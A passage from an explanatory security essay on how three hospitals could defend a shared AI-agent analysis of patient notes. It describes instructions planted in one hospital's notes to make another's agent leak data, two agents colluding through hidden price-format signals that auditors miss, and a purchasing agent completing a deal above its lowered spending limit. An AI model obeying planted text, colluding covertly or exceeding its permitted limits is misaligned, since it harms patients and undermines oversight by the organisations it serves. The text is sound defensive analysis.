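| Agent | Stores more of B's messages than the task requires | Its owner has instructed it to extract B's notes | It follows instructions planted in C's notes |

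The malicious and compromised versions often call for the same technical protection. A TEE, for example, restricts a dishonest administrator and a thief with the administrator's password in the same way. But penalties can deter only the dishonest administrator, and the other parties can expect A's help in finding out what happened only if A was compromised.

### Threats that occur together

Ko and colleagues assume a single malicious agent by default, though they note that coalitions make some attacks easier. With five roles in three conditions each, there are 90 ways to combine two different roles, and few hospitals would work through them all. It is quicker to ask what each protection relies on, and then suppose that this has failed too.

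A malicious venue and a compromised agent can together get around defences that address each separately. The TEE stops A's administrators from reading B's notes, and a filter on A's ordinary machines removes patient details from the report. But A also contributes notes, so it can plant an instruction for the model to copy B's notes into the report. Attestation doesn't reveal the instruction, and A can switch off the filter. The hospitals can close this gap by putting the filter inside the attested program and limiting the report to fixed fields.

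A malicious data holder can also help a malicious analyst. If a minimum group size applies to the combined records, C can add invented cases until one patient at B is enough to make a group appear, as with the planted conversations in Clio. The minimum must therefore apply to each hospital's records separately.

Two compromised agents would break the assumption that at most one hospital is corrupted. Both agents are more likely to be compromised if A and B use the same model or similar ones. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study measured ordinary errors, so the figure for planted text may be different. But the hospitals shouldn't treat their agents as independent just because the agents have different owners.

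### The resulting table

For each threat, the hospitals can now record a protection, what they still have to trust, and what could still go wrong:

| Threat | Protection | Remaining trust | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious coordinator | MPC | Enough hospitals don't collude | The total reveals the sum of the others' counts |
| Coordinator lies about a dropout | Malicious-secure MPC | Signing keys and the limit on corrupted parties | One hospital may be able to stop the run |
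| False count | Range proof and audit | The auditor | A plausible false number between audits |
| Analyst isolates a patient | Differential privacy with one budget | The code that keeps the budget | Less accurate answers; hospitals' counts remain visible |
| Venue reads the notes | TEE, with attestation checked by each hospital's own code | The chip, its maker and its physical security | Hardware attacks and side channels |
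| Venue reruns the analysis | An attested program that accepts each set of notes once, then deletes it | The program and the chip | A can still withhold the report |
| Planted text misleads an agent | Information-flow control and narrow permissions | The enforcing code and the machine it runs on | Wrong answers in a permitted form |
| Agent sends private data to another | Fixed message forms, checked at both ends | The forms and the checking code | Details hidden in a free-text field |
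| False finding spreads | A list of sources for every stored entry | The code that records the sources | A false statement from a genuine source |
| Same text misleads two agents | Different models and separate checks | The models' weaknesses differ | An attack that works on both |

The last column lists what the hospitals are accepting. They may decide that a withheld report is annoying but physical access to the notes is unacceptable, and so move the TEE away from hospital A.

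### Who can act on each risk

A protection is useful only if somebody is able to put it in place. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet strangers in an open environment. The three hospitals are in the second situation, where some controls belong to each hospital, some to their agreement, and others to the infrastructure they share. For the hospitals, the main controls in the report would look roughly like this:

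| Risk | Each hospital | Agreement | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions spread | Filters text and limits permissions | Requires joint attack tests | Allows only monitored channels and tags data with their origin |
| Private data reach another hospital | Keeps a separate context for each partner | Maps the permitted data flows and plans for leaks | None listed |
| Hospitals use the same word differently | Uses structured messages | Defines the word | Enforces a common message format |
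| Agent connects to an outside service | Lists the permitted services and tests the limits | None listed | None listed |
| A failure is visible only across hospitals | Monitors its own agents | Requires incident reports | Combines monitoring data |

The problem in the third row can occur without an attacker. If hospital A counts suspected drug reactions and hospital B counts only confirmed ones, the total is meaningless even though every message has the right format, and no hospital can fix that by itself.

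Permissions can also change during a task. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its owner lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent completes a deal above the new limit. Similarly, B might withdraw a patient's record after A's agent has confirmed that it has permission to use the record. Ordinary code should therefore check permission again just before the data leave B, because B cannot recall them afterwards.

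Some of the suggested controls look weaker given other evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend paraphrasing messages to disrupt planted instructions. But in Naik and colleagues' experiments, a weaker agent's paraphrase hid the attack's purpose from the stronger agent that might have refused it. The report presents its controls as options to weigh, and they were not tested together.

Its scope also leaves out people who break the agreed rules, so the division of work handles mistakes and compromised agents better than it handles a malicious hospital. If A runs the shared infrastructure, B and C need their own checks or an outside operator that none of the hospitals controls.

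### Tracing data and blame

Suppose the final report contains a false finding. A's log shows that the finding came from B's agent. B's log might show that B's agent took it from C, but that log is on B's machines. Ko and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a compromised finance agent changes a revenue forecast and another company's agent makes a large trade based on it. Neither company's log contains the whole chain of events.

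Pooling the logs would help, but privacy rules or contracts may forbid it, and the logs may contain the patient records that the hospitals are trying to protect. Even with complete logs, an auditor may miss a hidden signal. In another of Ko and colleagues' examples, two agents collude by writing a price as either 12.450 or 12.45. Each message looks normal, and an auditor would notice the pattern only by comparing the prices with what the other company's agent did next.

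Models add another difficulty because they mix their inputs, so the finished text doesn't show which source led to which sentence. Ko and colleagues propose training agents to hide a signature in what they write, but acknowledge that it would have to survive rephrasing by other agents. Their paper describes problems and research directions but doesn't test them. The hospitals could immediately use one of its proposed measurements, the share of randomly sampled results that can be traced all the way back to their sources.

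Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities, a log that reveals tampering, and records that each participant signs. A signature proves only that the hospital vouched for the record, not that the recorded action took place. But if A's record of a message differs from B's, investigators can tell which message to examine.

The hospitals could do this without pooling their logs. Each would keep its full log and publish only a signed hash of every entry. An independent investigator could later ask to see particular entries and check them against the hashes. Each hospital should add a random number to an entry before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who knew that the entry contained a count between 0 and 200, and could guess the rest of it, could find B's count by hashing all 201 possibilities.

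Even a complete trace may end at a sentence in C's table whose author nobody can identify. The hospitals' contract should therefore separate responsibility for damage from accusations of cheating. B can agree in advance to pay for the harm its agent causes, whoever misled the agent, while the 1,000,000 penalty applies only if there is evidence that B cheated deliberately.
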